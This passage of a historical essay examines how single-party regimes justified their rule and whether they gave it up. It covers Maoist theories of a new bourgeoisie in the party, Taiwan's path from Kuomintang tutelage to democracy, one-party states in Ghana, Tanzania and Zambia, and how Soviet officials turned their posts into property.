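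The Chinese editors agreed with Djilas that officials could become an exploiting class without legally owning anything. But Djilas blamed the party's monopoly on power, while the editors blamed Khrushchev. They admitted that some officials had been corrupt and highly paid under Stalin, but thought Stalin had kept those officials from ruling. His mistake, they wrote, was to announce too early that hostile classes had disappeared.

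"On Khrushchev's Phoney Communism" (1964) also gave a strained account of Khrushchev's purges. It cited his replacement of about 70 per cent of the 1952 Central Committee as proof that the new class was seizing control, but did not mention that Stalin had killed most of an earlier committee.

*Refutation of the So-Called Party of the Entire People* (Mao, 1964) lists fifteen measures to prevent the same thing in China, which the editors credited to Mao. Officials would do regular manual work, officers would serve periodically as common soldiers, and the gap between officials' and ordinary people's incomes would narrow. These measures resemble the Paris Commune's policy of paying officials workmen's wages, but the list omits elections and recall. It also requires the Communist Party to exist as long as the dictatorship of the proletariat, which Mao estimated could last several centuries.

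### How wages and office were supposed to create capitalists

In 1975, two of Mao's closest allies, Yao Wenyuan and Zhang Chunqiao (Chang Chun-chiao in older translations), worked out an economic explanation for the new bourgeoisie in the party. They were trying to explain how the party had produced Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, who had died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing after an alleged coup plot.

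Yao (1975), in *On the Social Basis of the Lin Piao Anti-Party Clique*, started from "bourgeois right", Marx's term for the inequality that remains when people are paid according to their work. China still used money and paid workers on an eight-grade scale. Yao argued that, unless the party restricted these practices, a few people would accumulate money and goods, legally or through theft and bribery, then turn the money into capital and hire labour. Once they were strong enough, they would look for allies in the party and seize the state.

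The claim that wage differences could produce capital is weak. The top industrial grade earned only about three times as much as the bottom one, and a machinist who saved his wages could not buy a factory. Yao also had to answer the complaints in the alleged coup plan, including one that peasants lacked food and clothing. Writing fifteen years after the famine, he called this a slander meant to turn peasants against collective farming.

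Zhang based his argument more on the power of office. In *On Exercising All-Round Dictatorship Over the Bourgeoisie* (1975), he reported that the state owned 97 per cent of industry's fixed assets in 1973 and that individual pedlars made 0.2 per cent of retail sales. Private business was too small to produce a ruling class. But Zhang argued that which class owned a factory "in fact and not just in name" depended on who led it. He quoted Mao's 1969 remark that in a fairly large majority of factories, real Marxists and the workers were not in charge.

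This is close to Shachtman's argument that workers own nationalised industry only if they control the state. But Shachtman would have judged control by whether workers could dismiss their rulers, while Zhang judged it by whether the leaders followed the correct political line. Under Zhang's test, two directors with the same salary and power over their workers could belong to opposite classes, although Djilas would have put both in the new class.

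Zhang wanted the dictatorship to continue until it had abolished all class distinctions, all the economic and social relations that supported them, and all the ideas that came from them. Some comrades thought they had gone far enough, and he warned them that stopping halfway was dangerous. He also denied that the party would soon confiscate people's property again, saying that China did not yet have enough goods to share. He blamed the "wind of communisation", the rush to pool property, on Liu Shaoqi and another disgraced leader. Zhang himself had praised free supply over graded wages in *On the Abolition of Bourgeois Rights*, which the party's newspaper reprinted in October 1958.

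### The Shanghai Commune

Mao's main remedy was to set ordinary people against the officials. In August 1966 the Central Committee launched the Cultural Revolution with a decision known as the Sixteen Points. It called for attacks on people in authority who were "taking the capitalist road" and for new committees elected as in the Paris Commune. An official commentary, *Study the 16 Points, Know Them Well And Apply Them*, explained that only the masses could liberate themselves. It also noted that Mao had personally guided the drafting of the Sixteen Points. The last heading in the Chinese Communist Party's *Guidelines for the Great Proletarian Cultural Revolution* (1966) names Mao's thought as the guide for action.

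Students formed groups of Red Guards, who humiliated and beat teachers and officials, and killed some of them. In Shanghai, factory workers also organised, and in January 1967 they overthrew the city's party leadership with Mao's approval. On 5 February they and their allies proclaimed the Shanghai People's Commune. Zhang, whom Mao's circle had sent from Beijing, was in charge. The commune's founders promised elections on the model of the Paris Commune, but held none before it ended.

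A week later Mao summoned Zhang and Yao to Beijing and met them three times, according to a transcript that Red Guards published, *Talks At Three Meetings With Comrades Chang Ch'un-ch'iao And Yao Wen-yuan* (1967). He greeted them by asking about rival rebel groups that had come to the capital to accuse them. He objected that if every city copied the Commune, the country might have to change its name and seek diplomatic recognition again. He thought communes were too weak to suppress counter-revolutionaries. He asked where the party would fit, and insisted that there had to be a party at the centre, whatever people called it.

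*Shanghai Municipal Revolutionary Committee Holds Grand Meeting* describes a rally on 24 February at which Zhang passed on Mao's instructions. A "revolutionary committee" of rebels, party officials and soldiers replaced the Commune, which had lasted nineteen days, and Zhang remained in charge. By September 1968 every province had such a committee, and army officers headed most of them.

Mao had some practical reasons for caution. Rebel factions were fighting each other, and nobody had elected the Commune's leaders, so he did not overturn a vote. Hongsheng Jiang (2016), in *Recovering a Lost History*, thinks some of the Shanghai rebels' measures still anticipated a state that would begin to wither away. But Mao's objection about the party applied to elected communes too. His own theory placed the new bourgeoisie inside the party, and an elected commune would have let people remove its officials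 without the party's permission. Mao kept the party in charge and replaced the people who ran it.

### The student who took the theory literally

In January 1968 Yang Xiguang, a nineteen-year-old in Changsha, wrote the essay "Whither China?" for an alliance of rebel groups in Hunan province. He argued that about 90 per cent of senior officials had become a "red capitalist" class, and that replacing individuals would not help because the problem was the officials' relation to the people. He wanted to destroy the old state machine, including the regular army's control over weapons, and govern China through communes whose officials the people could elect and recall.

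Yang thought Shanghai had shown that this could work. He wrote that when officials lost their posts in January 1967, people found that factories could run without them. The evidence was weak, since the upheaval lasted only weeks and disrupted transport and production in many places. Yang still revered Mao, and explained Mao's preference for revolutionary committees as a tactical retreat until the people were ready.

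National leaders denounced the essay within weeks. The police arrested Yang, and he spent ten years in prison and labour camp. He later became a well-known economist under the name Yang Xiaokai.

Mao also turned against the students. In July 1968 he sent some 30,000 workers to stop the fighting at Tsinghua University. When student leaders complained of a "black hand" behind the workers, Mao told them the hand was his. The government then sent millions of young people from the cities to work in the countryside.

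### How many people died

In *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014), the sociologist Andrew Walder estimated the death toll from 2,213 county and city annals. These are local histories, most of which officials published after Mao's death. They often give dates and casualties for particular events, so he could distinguish fights between rebel factions from killings by the authorities. Many give few details or leave deaths out. After adjusting for this, Walder put the toll at between 1.1 and 1.6 million.

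The authorities killed most of the victims while restoring order. The worst period began in 1968, when soldiers, militia and the new revolutionary committees crushed the remaining rebels and searched for hidden class enemies. The annals' sponsors had little reason to exaggerate killings by local governments, which makes this finding more credible.

### What the movement achieved

Sympathetic writers point to what villages gained. By the mid-1970s more than a million "barefoot doctors", peasants with a few months' medical training, were giving vaccinations and basic treatment. Secondary schools spread through the countryside. The encyclopedia article *People's commune* adds that rural workshops taught people technical skills. Dongping Han, who grew up in a Shandong village, argued in *The Unknown Cultural Revolution* (2000) that peasants also became bolder in criticising local officials. Many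 officials had to spend time doing farm work and living more like the people they governed.

In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen found that ordinary mortality in India was so much higher than in China that it caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. They also thought the famine could last three years because China had no free press or opposition parties. China's health gains were substantial, but some of them began before 1966, and training villagers to give vaccinations did not require persecuting teachers.

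### Why nobody could use the theory against Mao

Mao's defenders can reasonably argue that the rebels needed a powerful protector. In the summer of 1966, party work teams branded thousands of students as enemies for attacking university officials, and stopped only when Mao withdrew the teams. Rakovsky had wanted to cut the Soviet party apparatus by three-quarters but had nobody to carry out the cuts. Mao could bring down officials throughout the country because he had the army's support and enormous personal prestige.

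The rebels had leverage only while Mao protected them. The theory gave them no grounds for opposing him, because an official counted as bourgeois if he followed the wrong line, and Mao decided which line was right. Lin Biao was Mao's chosen successor in 1969 and counted as a representative of the new bourgeoisie two years later, although his rank and income had hardly changed. If people had judged leaders by their power and freedom from recall, Mao, who had chaired the party since 1943, would have been the most obvious member of the new bourgeoisie.

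Yao expected the struggle to take several generations, and quoted Mao's prediction that struggles would continue even under communism. A vanguard that must keep finding new capitalists among its own officials has no clear point at which to give up power. When Mao died on 9 September 1976, his allies lost his protection. On 6 October other party leaders ordered the arrest of Zhang, Yao, Mao's widow Jiang Qing, and Wang Hongwen, who had led Shanghai's rebel workers. The commander of Mao's bodyguard helped carry out the arrests. In Shanghai, supporters of the four had a large armed militia and planned an uprising, but they abandoned it within days. Many Chinese people celebrated the arrests, according to the Swedish archive Marxistarkiv.

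## Single-party rule as preparation for democracy: Taiwan and postcolonial Africa, 1924 to 1996

The Kuomintang, or Nationalist Party, which Mao defeated in 1949, had also promised that its rule would be temporary. It governed mainland China from 1928 and then Taiwan, where it handed over the presidency after losing the 2000 election. It claimed to be preparing the people for democracy and never promised to abolish the state, so its promise was more modest than the communists' and easier to check.

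### Sun Yat-sen's three stages

Sun Yat-sen, the party's founder, was briefly president of the republic that replaced the Chinese empire in 1912. Within a few years, rival generals had divided the country between them. In *Selections from A Program of National Reconstruction*, Sun (1918) blamed this on revolutionaries who had destroyed the monarchy and built nothing in its place. He planned to start with military government, followed by a period of "political tutelage" in which the revolutionary government would teach people to run their own districts, and then constitutional government. Sun agreed with his opponents that most Chinese people knew too little about politics, but he argued that this was a reason to teach them, just as a boy who cannot read should be sent to school.

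The 1918 plan set time limits. Each district would elect its own officers after three years under a provisional constitution. Six years after the whole country became stable, the self-governing districts would elect a national assembly to write a permanent constitution.

By April 1924 Sun had replaced the time limits with tests. His *Programme of National Reconstruction* required a district to complete a census and a land survey, organise an efficient police force and build roads before it could govern itself. Its people had to be able to use four rights: electing officials, recalling them, proposing laws and voting on laws in referendums. They also had to pledge to carry out the principles of the revolution. Once every district in a province governed itself, the province would move to constitutional government, and once more than half the provinces had done so, a national congress would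 adopt a constitution. The government would resign three months after the election that followed.

These tests were much clearer than the disappearance of classes, because anyone could see whether a district had roads. But the pledge could exclude people who disagreed with the party, and even elected officials had to pass an examination set by the central government. Sun named nobody outside the government to certify that a district was ready. He also set no time limits, so a government that was slow to build roads could stay in power longer.

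Sun's party had just reorganised on Leninist lines with Soviet help. According to *Wu Zhihui’s Letter and Chen Jiongming’s Reply*, Wu Zhihui, a leading member, wrote that same month that he would follow Lenin's example and "groom" Sun as the leader who would unify China by force.

### From tutelage to emergency rule

Sun died in 1925. Armies under his successor, Chiang Kai-shek, took Beijing in 1928, and the party announced that tutelage had begun. In 1929 it limited tutelage to six years. The philosopher Hu Shi objected that people learn to govern themselves by doing it, and that officials also needed training in obeying the law. The party reprimanded him. When the six years ended in 1935, hardly any county had passed Sun's tests. The government published a draft constitution in 1936, but Japan's invasion the next year kept the assembly that was supposed to adopt it from meeting.

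A constitution finally took effect in December 1947, officially ending tutelage. The country was in a civil war with the communists, who had boycotted the assembly that wrote the constitution. Less than five months later, the National Assembly added Temporary Provisions that let the president take emergency measures without the legislature's usual approval. Taiwan Politics Database's *The ROC Constitution* gives their full title, which made them effective "During the Period of Communist Rebellion". In 1960 the Assembly amended the provisions to exempt the president from the two-term limit, and Chiang remained president until he died in 1975.

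The Nationalist government imposed martial law on Taiwan in May 1949 and fled there that December, with more than a million soldiers and civilians. Many Taiwanese already hated the Nationalists. In 1947 their troops had put down protests on the island, killing between 18,000 and 28,000 people by a later official estimate. Under martial law nobody could form a new party, and military courts could try civilians.

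The party had first tied the end of single-party rule to the people learning enough, but now tied it to retaking the mainland, which it had almost no chance of doing. Legislators elected on the mainland in 1947 and 1948 kept their seats for more than forty years on the ground that their constituents could not vote. Taiwan would have passed most of Sun's practical tests in 1950, because Japan's colonial government had left behind censuses, land surveys, police and roads.

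### How the party allowed competition

From 1950 the Kuomintang let Taiwanese voters elect county magistrates and local councils. Independents could stand, but when the publisher Lei Chen tried to found an opposition party in 1960, the authorities imprisoned him for ten years. In the 1970s independent politicians began to coordinate their campaigns, and in 1977 they won 21 of the 77 seats in the provincial assembly. Two years later a rally in Kaohsiung ended in clashes with the police, and the government imprisoned most of the independents' leaders. Some of the prisoners' wives and defence lawyers then stood for office and won.

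In September 1986 the opposition illegally founded the Democratic Progressive Party. President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and a former head of the secret police, left its founders alone. He lifted martial law in July 1987 and died six months later. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, declared the period of communist rebellion over in 1991, although the communists still governed the mainland. Taiwan's voters chose an entirely new legislature in 1992 and elected the president directly for the first time in March 1996, while China was firing test missiles into the sea nearby. Lee won with 54 per cent. In 2000 the Kuomintang split, and it gave up the presidency after the opposition's Chen Shui-bian won with 39 per cent.

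### Why it happened when it did

The constitution of 1947 helped the reformers, who could restore and amend it without having to agree on a new one. But it had existed for almost forty years, so it does not explain why the party acted in 1986. Local elections are a better explanation. They gave opposition politicians experience and followers and taught the Kuomintang how to win votes, so one would expect pressure to build gradually over decades. If opposition organisation was decisive, reform should have followed its high points. But after the high point of 1979 the government imprisoned the organisers, and Chiang set up a committee on political reform in spring 1986, before the new opposition party existed.

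Foreign pressure also doesn't fully match the timing of Taiwan's reforms. Taiwan lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and American diplomatic recognition at the start of 1979. The government responded to the second loss by cancelling an election due within days. American pressure became more effective in the mid-1980s, because Taiwan still bought its weapons from the United States. In October 1984 gangsters working for Taiwan's military intelligence killed Henry Liu, a critic of Chiang, at his home in California, and members of Congress questioned whether arms sales should continue. Chiang lifted martial law more than two years before the Berlin Wall opened, although Inside Story also lists the end of the cold war among the pressures on the party.

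Chiang's own decision best fits the timing of the first steps. He was seriously ill, had said that no relative would succeed him, and had enough authority to overrule the conservatives in his party. But no one could have used this explanation to predict a date without knowing his intentions, and the most important elections took place after his death.

The political scientists Slater and Wong (2012) argue in *Conceding and Thriving* that the Kuomintang allowed democracy because it was strong. Unlike a military government, a ruling party can allow democracy and stay in office by winning a free election. A party at the height of its power has little reason to take the risk, while one in steep decline expects defeat and perhaps revenge. Slater and Wong therefore expect parties to concede in a "bittersweet spot" between the two, after a clear warning such as a bad election, an economic crisis,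 mass protests or a threat from a foreign patron. The Kuomintang had presided over rapid growth and still won roughly two-thirds of the vote in 1986, although its support had begun to slip. In a later book, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022), they write that there was "no real threat to the party's political dominance".

This fits the thirteen years between the end of martial law and the party's defeat, but the spot is hard to recognise in advance. The 1977 election was also a clear warning to a strong party, and repression followed. In 2012 Slater and Wong thought Singapore's ruling party was in the ideal position to concede after a mild setback the year before. It has made no comparable concession since and still wins elections. They also thought Malaysia's ruling party had missed its best chance in 1998, yet it stayed in power for another twenty years.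 They acknowledge that their argument is about probabilities and that a leader still has to choose.

If the Kuomintang gave up its guaranteed hold on power when it expected to keep winning elections, Taiwan is weaker evidence that a ruling party will keep a promise that means losing power. By 2000, the party would have had to cancel an established election to stay in office.

### Nyerere and Nkrumah

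Julius Nyerere led Tanganyika to independence from Britain in 1961 and became president of Tanzania in 1964, when Tanganyika united with Zanzibar. Unlike Sun, who thought his people needed lessons before they could have democracy, Nyerere argued in his 1963 essay "Democracy and the Party System" that his people already had it and that a second party would spoil it.

*Nyerere and the African Theory of Democracy* (Masabo 2023) quotes the main passages from Nyerere. His model was the village, where "the elders sit under the big tree, and talk until they agree". He thought members of parliament should likewise speak for the people who sent them, not for parties. He wrote that African parties differed from European ones because they began as movements "formed to challenge foreigners who ruled over us" and had represented the whole nation from the start. His own party had won all but one seat in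 1960.

Nyerere also thought two-party politics was bad whether or not the parties agreed on fundamentals. If they disagreed, the country was close to civil war. If they agreed, their rivalry was as artificial as that between two football teams, according to *The one-party state in Tanzania*. But most political disputes fall between these extremes. People can disagree strongly about taxes or land without wanting a war. Talking until everyone agrees also protects a minority only if the leaders must wait for its agreement.

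Nyerere planned better safeguards than Lenin did. According to *Mwalimu Nyerere’s Thoughts on Party System and Democracy*, he opposed vanguard parties because they restricted membership. He wanted a party that anyone could join. He also wrote that representative democracy required regular chances to vote the government out. Tanzania met this standard only in part. From 1965, voters in most constituencies chose between two candidates from the ruling party, and that year they voted out several office-holders, including the finance minister. In presidential elections, they could vote only yes or no to Nyerere. He set no end condition for single-party rule because he did not regard it as an emergency measure, though in 1995 he defended it as the most appropriate system "in the circumstances of time".

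Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, made a claim closer to the Jacobins'. In his autobiography, published that year, he wrote that a former colony had to achieve in a generation what had taken other countries three hundred years. He added that even a democratic constitution might need the support of "emergency measures of a totalitarian kind" in the period after independence, but he did not say how long that period would last. He feared, with some reason, that regional parties would break up the country. The National Liberation Movement, based in the Ashanti region, wanted a federation, and its supporters had fought Nkrumah's in the streets.

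### What the critics expected

Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, worked for the Algerian independence movement and supported revolution against colonial rule. In *The Wretched of the Earth*, Fanon (1961) called the single party "the modern form of the dictatorship of the bourgeoisie, unmasked, unpainted, unscrupulous and cynical". He argued that the educated middle class of a new African state owned almost no industry, so it could get rich only through government posts and dealings with foreign companies. In his account, this class needed a popular leader to protect it. The public trusted the leader because of the independence struggle, and he kept reminding people of it while his colleagues made money.

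Fanon thought the party changed once its local leaders had administrative jobs. It had once passed people's demands up, but now it mainly passed instructions down and became "a means of private advancement". Djilas had described communist officials in a similar way four years earlier. Fanon's remedy was a decentralised party that listened to peasants. He put little faith in rival parties, so he relied on the party's good character almost as much as Nyerere did.

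The St Lucian economist Arthur Lewis, who had been Nkrumah's economic adviser, wrote in *Politics in West Africa* (1965) that single-party rulers had seized power that voters had never given them. "They make a desert of democracy and call it social peace," he wrote. Lewis thought people were still much more loyal to their ethnic group than to the nation. He proposed proportional representation and coalition governments, with every party offered seats in the cabinet.

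The reviewer replied that the parties that won independence were national, while the ethnic parties tended to be in opposition and many were just as intolerant. He thought Ghana's National Liberation Movement would probably have been no more democratic than Nkrumah. That is a fair point about who would have governed, but it does not justify letting either side ban the other. Lewis's proposal would have given small groups some leverage, since a coalition needs its members' consent. Its weakness is that if every party sits in the cabinet, voters have no opposition ready to replace the government.

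### Ghana, Tanzania and Zambia

Ghana's parliament passed a law in 1958 that let the government detain people for up to five years without trial. In January 1964 Nkrumah held a referendum on making his party the only legal one, and officials announced that 99.9 per cent had voted yes. At the parliamentary election the following year, all the party's candidates took their seats without a vote. Only soldiers and police could still remove Nkrumah, and they did so in February 1966 while he was visiting Asia. Crowds in Accra celebrated. The reviewer of Lewis's book hoped that this coup and the one in Nigeria might begin a recovery. But civil war broke out in Nigeria in 1967, and soldiers overthrew Ghana's elected governments in 1972 and 1981.

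Tanzania made a serious attempt to prevent what Fanon had described. Nyerere explained in *Ujamaa* that, without a clear statement of policy, some government and party actions had encouraged non-socialist values. In 1967 the party adopted a leadership code in the Arusha Declaration that barred senior officials from owning shares, sitting on the boards of private companies, drawing two salaries or letting out houses. The code limited corruption for a time, but it also left officials who obeyed it with little to live on if they lost their posts.

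The code gave ordinary people no way to stop a bad policy. In 1968 Nyerere wrote that only willing members could build socialist villages. In 1973 he announced that everyone in the countryside had to live in a village within three years, and officials moved at least five million people, burning some of their old houses so that they could not return. The upheaval came during a drought, and the country had to import large amounts of grain. Tanzania avoided a famine like China's, partly because families still grew their own food and foreign governments sent aid. Workers could not easily organise a protest, since the president appointed the top two officials of the only trade union and the government controlled its finances, as *Nyerere of Tanzania* (1970) describes.

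Nyerere retired as president in 1985, which very few African leaders had done voluntarily, and stayed on as party chairman until 1990. That year he said Tanzanians should discuss allowing other parties. About three-quarters of the people a government commission heard from preferred to keep one party, but the commission recommended competition, and parliament legalised opposition parties in 1992. The ruling party had dropped its leadership code the year before, so officials could now acquire property they would keep if the party lost an election. The party won in 1995 and has governed ever since. In October 2025 officials credited its candidate with almost 98 per cent of the vote after barring her main opponents.

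Kenneth Kaunda, Zambia's president since independence in 1964, banned other parties in 1972 after violence between their supporters and a split in his own party. Zambia depended on copper, and its price collapsed in the mid-1970s. The trade union federation had kept its own leaders, and its miners could stop the exports that funded the government. In June 1990, when the government doubled the price of maize meal, riots killed more than twenty people and a soldier announced a coup on the radio. The union leader Frederick Chiluba then headed a movement for multiparty elections. Kaunda agreed to hold a multiparty election two years early and seems to have thought he could win. He lost by 76 per cent to 24 in October 1991 and handed over power within days. In Slater and Wong's terms, he conceded too late to keep power.

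### The end of single-party constitutions

Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle's *Democratic Experiments in Africa* (1997) counted 29 African countries with single-party constitutions in 1989 and none by 1994. Twenty-nine countries in the region also held founding elections, the first competitive ones after authoritarian rule, between 1989 and 1994. Sixteen of these led to full democratic transitions, according to Afrobarometer's *Still no alternative*, citing Bratton. Incumbents lost in 13 countries, according to The EastAfrican's *Africa's constitutional democracies* (2018), which is far fewer than the number that legalised rival parties.

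Single-party governments with very different ideologies gave way within five years of each other, which suggests that few did so because their people had become ready for democracy. *Democracy in Africa* points out that the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe had changed the international climate. Western governments and lenders began to make aid conditional on democratic reform. In Kenya, donors suspended new aid in November 1991, and President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise other parties about a week later. Donor pressure did much less to remove him from office. He won the 1992 election with little more than a third of the vote because the opposition had split.

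Bratton and van de Walle gave more weight to protests at home. In Benin, where strikes had spread and the government could no longer pay its soldiers, Mathieu Kérékou called a national conference, which took away most of his powers. Voters removed him in 1991. The new authorities gave him immunity from prosecution, and in 1996 he ran again and won. In 1991, Togo also held a national conference, but its president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, had filled the army with men from his own region. These soldiers attacked the office of the prime minister the conference had chosen, and Eyadéma kept power until he died in 2005.

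Protesters in Togo also made it hard for Eyadéma to stay in power, but his soldiers were willing to endure the hardship with him and had much to fear from a new government. Kérékou's soldiers had gone unpaid, and he could expect to live safely at home after losing. The Kuomintang's leaders had even less to fear, since they kept their freedom and their party kept its enormous property for years afterwards. Nkrumah had left no lawful way to remove him, so he could not lose an election and retire, and he died in exile in 1972.

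Kaunda fared worse than Kérékou. In 1996 Chiluba's government amended the constitution so that only people whose parents were both Zambian could become president. Kaunda's parents had come from what is now Malawi, so he could not stand again. The next year, after a failed coup, the police arrested him on Christmas Day, and he spent months in detention before the state dropped the case. Other presidents considering a free election could see how Zambia had treated Kaunda after he allowed one.

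## The end of communist rule in Europe and what its officials kept, 1985 to the 2020s

Europe's communist parties lost power in the same years as many of Africa's single parties. At the start of 1989 the European parties governed nine countries, and by the end of 1991 all of them had lost their monopoly on power. None had claimed to have achieved the classless society that was supposed to end its rule.

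### What weakened the governments

Western analysts put Soviet economic growth at about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s but about 2 per cent in the early 1980s. The price of oil, the country's most valuable export, fell by about half in 1986. Several Soviet allies had borrowed heavily from Western banks. In October 1989 East Germany's chief planner told the leadership that just stopping the country's debt from growing would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 per cent the next year.

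Economic trouble alone does not explain why some communist governments fell and others survived. Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, rationed food and heating to pay off the country's foreign debt. He had paid almost all of it by the spring of 1989 and was overthrown that December. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third after Soviet aid ended, but its government survived.

In Poland, debt gave workers more leverage. The government could not pay its creditors without raising prices, and price rises led to strikes. In 1980 strikers won the right to form an independent union, Solidarity, which soon had nearly ten million members. The government banned it under martial law, but it survived underground with help from the Catholic Church, and new strikes in 1988 forced the government to negotiate. The two sides agreed to an election that reserved 65 per cent of the lower house for the communists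 and their allies. In June 1989 Solidarity won all the remaining seats there and 99 of the 100 in the new senate. The communists' smaller allies then changed sides, and in August a Solidarity adviser became prime minister.

Soviet troops had put down revolts in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, told the United Nations in December 1988 that every country was free to choose its own system. In August 1989 he turned down Ceaușescu's appeal for joint action against Poland's Solidarity-led government. Kotlyarov (2024) argues that Soviet officials' positions were very secure by the 1980s and that Gorbachev expected openness and democracy to benefit the state. Taiwan's Kuomintang conceded democracy with similar confidence, though Taiwan's economy gave it much better grounds. Gorbachev showed less restraint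 at home, where Soviet soldiers killed protesters in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius.

East Germans gained leverage over their government by leaving. In September 1989 Hungary let them cross its border into Austria, and more than 200,000 left East Germany that year before the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Many were young skilled workers whom the state could not easily replace. Their departure also encouraged protests by those who stayed.

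The governments still had enough armed men to stop the protests if those men were willing to shoot. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where thousands of police, soldiers and militia were waiting. Local party officials had joined a public appeal for calm, no clear order came from Berlin, and the police let the march pass. In Romania, soldiers shot at protesters for several days before the army changed sides, and more than a thousand people died.

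In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance. The coup collapsed within three days. Yeltsin banned the Communist Party that November, and the Soviet Union broke up in December.

### Why the army obeyed in Beijing

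Chinese students began demonstrating in Beijing's Tiananmen Square in April 1989 for a freer press and talks with the government. When the party declared martial law on 20 May, residents blocked the army's trucks and the troops pulled back. On the night of 3 June, the night before Poland voted, the soldiers returned and shot their way into the city, killing people in the streets leading to the square. The government admitted to about 300 deaths, including soldiers, while outside estimates range from several hundred to more than two thousand.

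The Chinese party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law and lost his post. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing and went to prison. But neither man called on others to resist, and other officers led Xu's troops in.

The political scientists Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, explain this obedience by how the party had come to power. They argue that violent social revolutions produce long-lasting governments because they provoke wars. The new rulers seize property or try to spread the revolution abroad, and the people they threaten fight back, often with foreign help. War followed 17 of the 20 revolutions they studied. Some of the new governments lost and disappeared. Those that survived had destroyed most of the organisations that might have led an opposition. Their leaders regarded defection as treason, and the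 party had built the army itself. Army officers were more willing to shoot protesters because they saw themselves as part of the revolution.

Poland's communists owed their power largely to the Soviet army and had never destroyed the Catholic Church. When Gorbachev withdrew his protection, they had to rely on soldiers who had no revolution of their own to defend.

Levitsky and Way found their 20 cases by searching a list of 355 autocracies since 1900 and then checking for very short-lived governments. About 71 per cent of the revolutionary governments lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. They and the political scientist Jean Lachapelle tested this difference statistically in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*. The advantage remains when they allow for wealth, growth and oil, but 20 cases is a small sample. Because they searched among autocracies,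 the figures cannot show that every revolution leads to autocracy, though Levitsky and Way give other reasons for thinking so.

The theory explains the communist governments that survived better than those that fell. In 1989, communist parties still governed six of the listed countries outside Africa. Those in China, Vietnam and Cuba stayed in power, but those in the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Albania did not. The age of the regimes may be part of the reason. Deng Xiaoping, who had the final say in Beijing, had been a political commissar in China's civil war, while the men who led the Bolsheviks through Russia's were long dead by 1991.

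If Levitsky and Way are right, people should be especially doubtful when a government that won a revolutionary war promises to give up power. The war may justify concentrating power, but it also tends to destroy whatever could later force the government to leave.

### How posts became property

Soviet officials began turning their posts into property before communist rule ended. A 1987 law gave the directors of state enterprises much more control over production and profits, and weakened the ministries that supervised them. A 1988 law allowed cooperatives, many of which were in effect private firms. A director could have a relative set up a cooperative, then sell it the factory's output at the low state price. The cooperative could resell the goods for whatever buyers would pay and keep the profit, while the factory paid the costs.

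The party's youth league, the Komsomol, had another advantage. Soviet enterprises paid wages in cash but settled bills with one another in bookkeeping credits they could not withdraw. The Komsomol's new technical centres could do work for enterprises and turn these credits into cash. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a Komsomol official at a Moscow chemistry institute, ran one of these centres and used the profits to start a bank, Menatep.

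In *Stealing the State*, the political scientist Steven Solnick argues that officials then stopped obeying orders and seized the assets they were supposed to manage, in a process like a bank run. In a bank run, depositors who would have left their money alone rush to withdraw it because others are doing so. Similarly, an official who saw colleagues taking state property without punishment had good reason to take his share before it was gone, so officials did not need to conspire. This explains how the state could lose control so quickly, but it depends on Gorbachev having failed to punish the first officials who took assets.

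Yeltsin had defeated the Soviet leadership while holding office within the Soviet state. *Perestroika's Demise* (Hahn, 2015) uses the term "revolution from above" for a seizure of power by an opposition that controls part of the state. Yeltsin's government kept many of the old administrators and needed factory directors' support to privatise industry. From 1992 it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but also let each company's managers and workers buy a 51 per cent stake cheaply. Most companies chose this option. By 1994 managers and workers held around two-thirds of the shares in a typical privatised company, but the workers had little say over how their directors ran it.

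The government privatised the most valuable companies later and on worse terms. In late 1995 it was short of money and wanted bankers' support in the coming presidential election. Under a scheme called loans for shares, banks lent it money and took shares in large companies as security. Banks ran the auctions for the right to make these loans. Oneximbank organised the auction for a controlling stake in Norilsk Nickel, disqualified a rival bid of $355 million and won with $170.1 million. The government never repaid the loans, so the banks could sell the shares, usually to companies connected to them. Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of the oil company Yukos through the same scheme.

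### Where the new elites came from

Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White published the best-known study of the Russian elite in 1996. They found from biographical data that about 75 per cent of Yeltsin's closest circle, 82 per cent of regional leaders and 61 per cent of the business elite came from the Soviet nomenklatura, the officials whose posts the party had controlled.

These figures can overstate continuity. T. H. Rigby, in *New Top Elites for Old in Russian Politics* (1999), agreed that well over half of the political elite came from the late-Soviet one. But when he compared the 135 people at the very top in 1988 with the 98 there in 1996, he found that hardly any had moved directly from one group to the other. Most of the new leaders had held fairly senior jobs below that level. Lane, in *Transition under Eltsin* (1997), objected that the nomenklatura had never been a united group,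 so a person's former place in it was a poor guide to whether the elite had changed.

A larger project compared several countries. In *The development of social stratification and recruitment of elites in Eastern Europe*, Szelenyi and Treiman (1991) proposed treating 1989 as a natural experiment, because institutions had changed abruptly while the people had stayed much the same. They wanted to know whether the old elite would keep its place or be replaced. Szelenyi (2016) lists the countries surveyed as Russia, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Bulgaria and Poland.

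Eyal, Szelenyi and Townsley found in *Making Capitalism Without Capitalists* that fewer than 2 per cent of the managers of larger firms in Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic in 1993 had been party or state officials in 1988. In Russia the figure was about 10 per cent. More than two-thirds of the chief executives in Central Europe had been managers under communism. Educated technicians and middle managers did well, while many senior political officials took early retirement and lived modestly. The three sociologists had expected communist officials to turn political power into private wealth.

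The 10 per cent in the 1993 survey and the 61 per cent in Kryshtanovskaya and White's study conflict less than they seem to, because the survey counted factory directors, who belonged to the nomenklatura, as managers. Both results are consistent with people who ran factories doing better than people who ran party committees.

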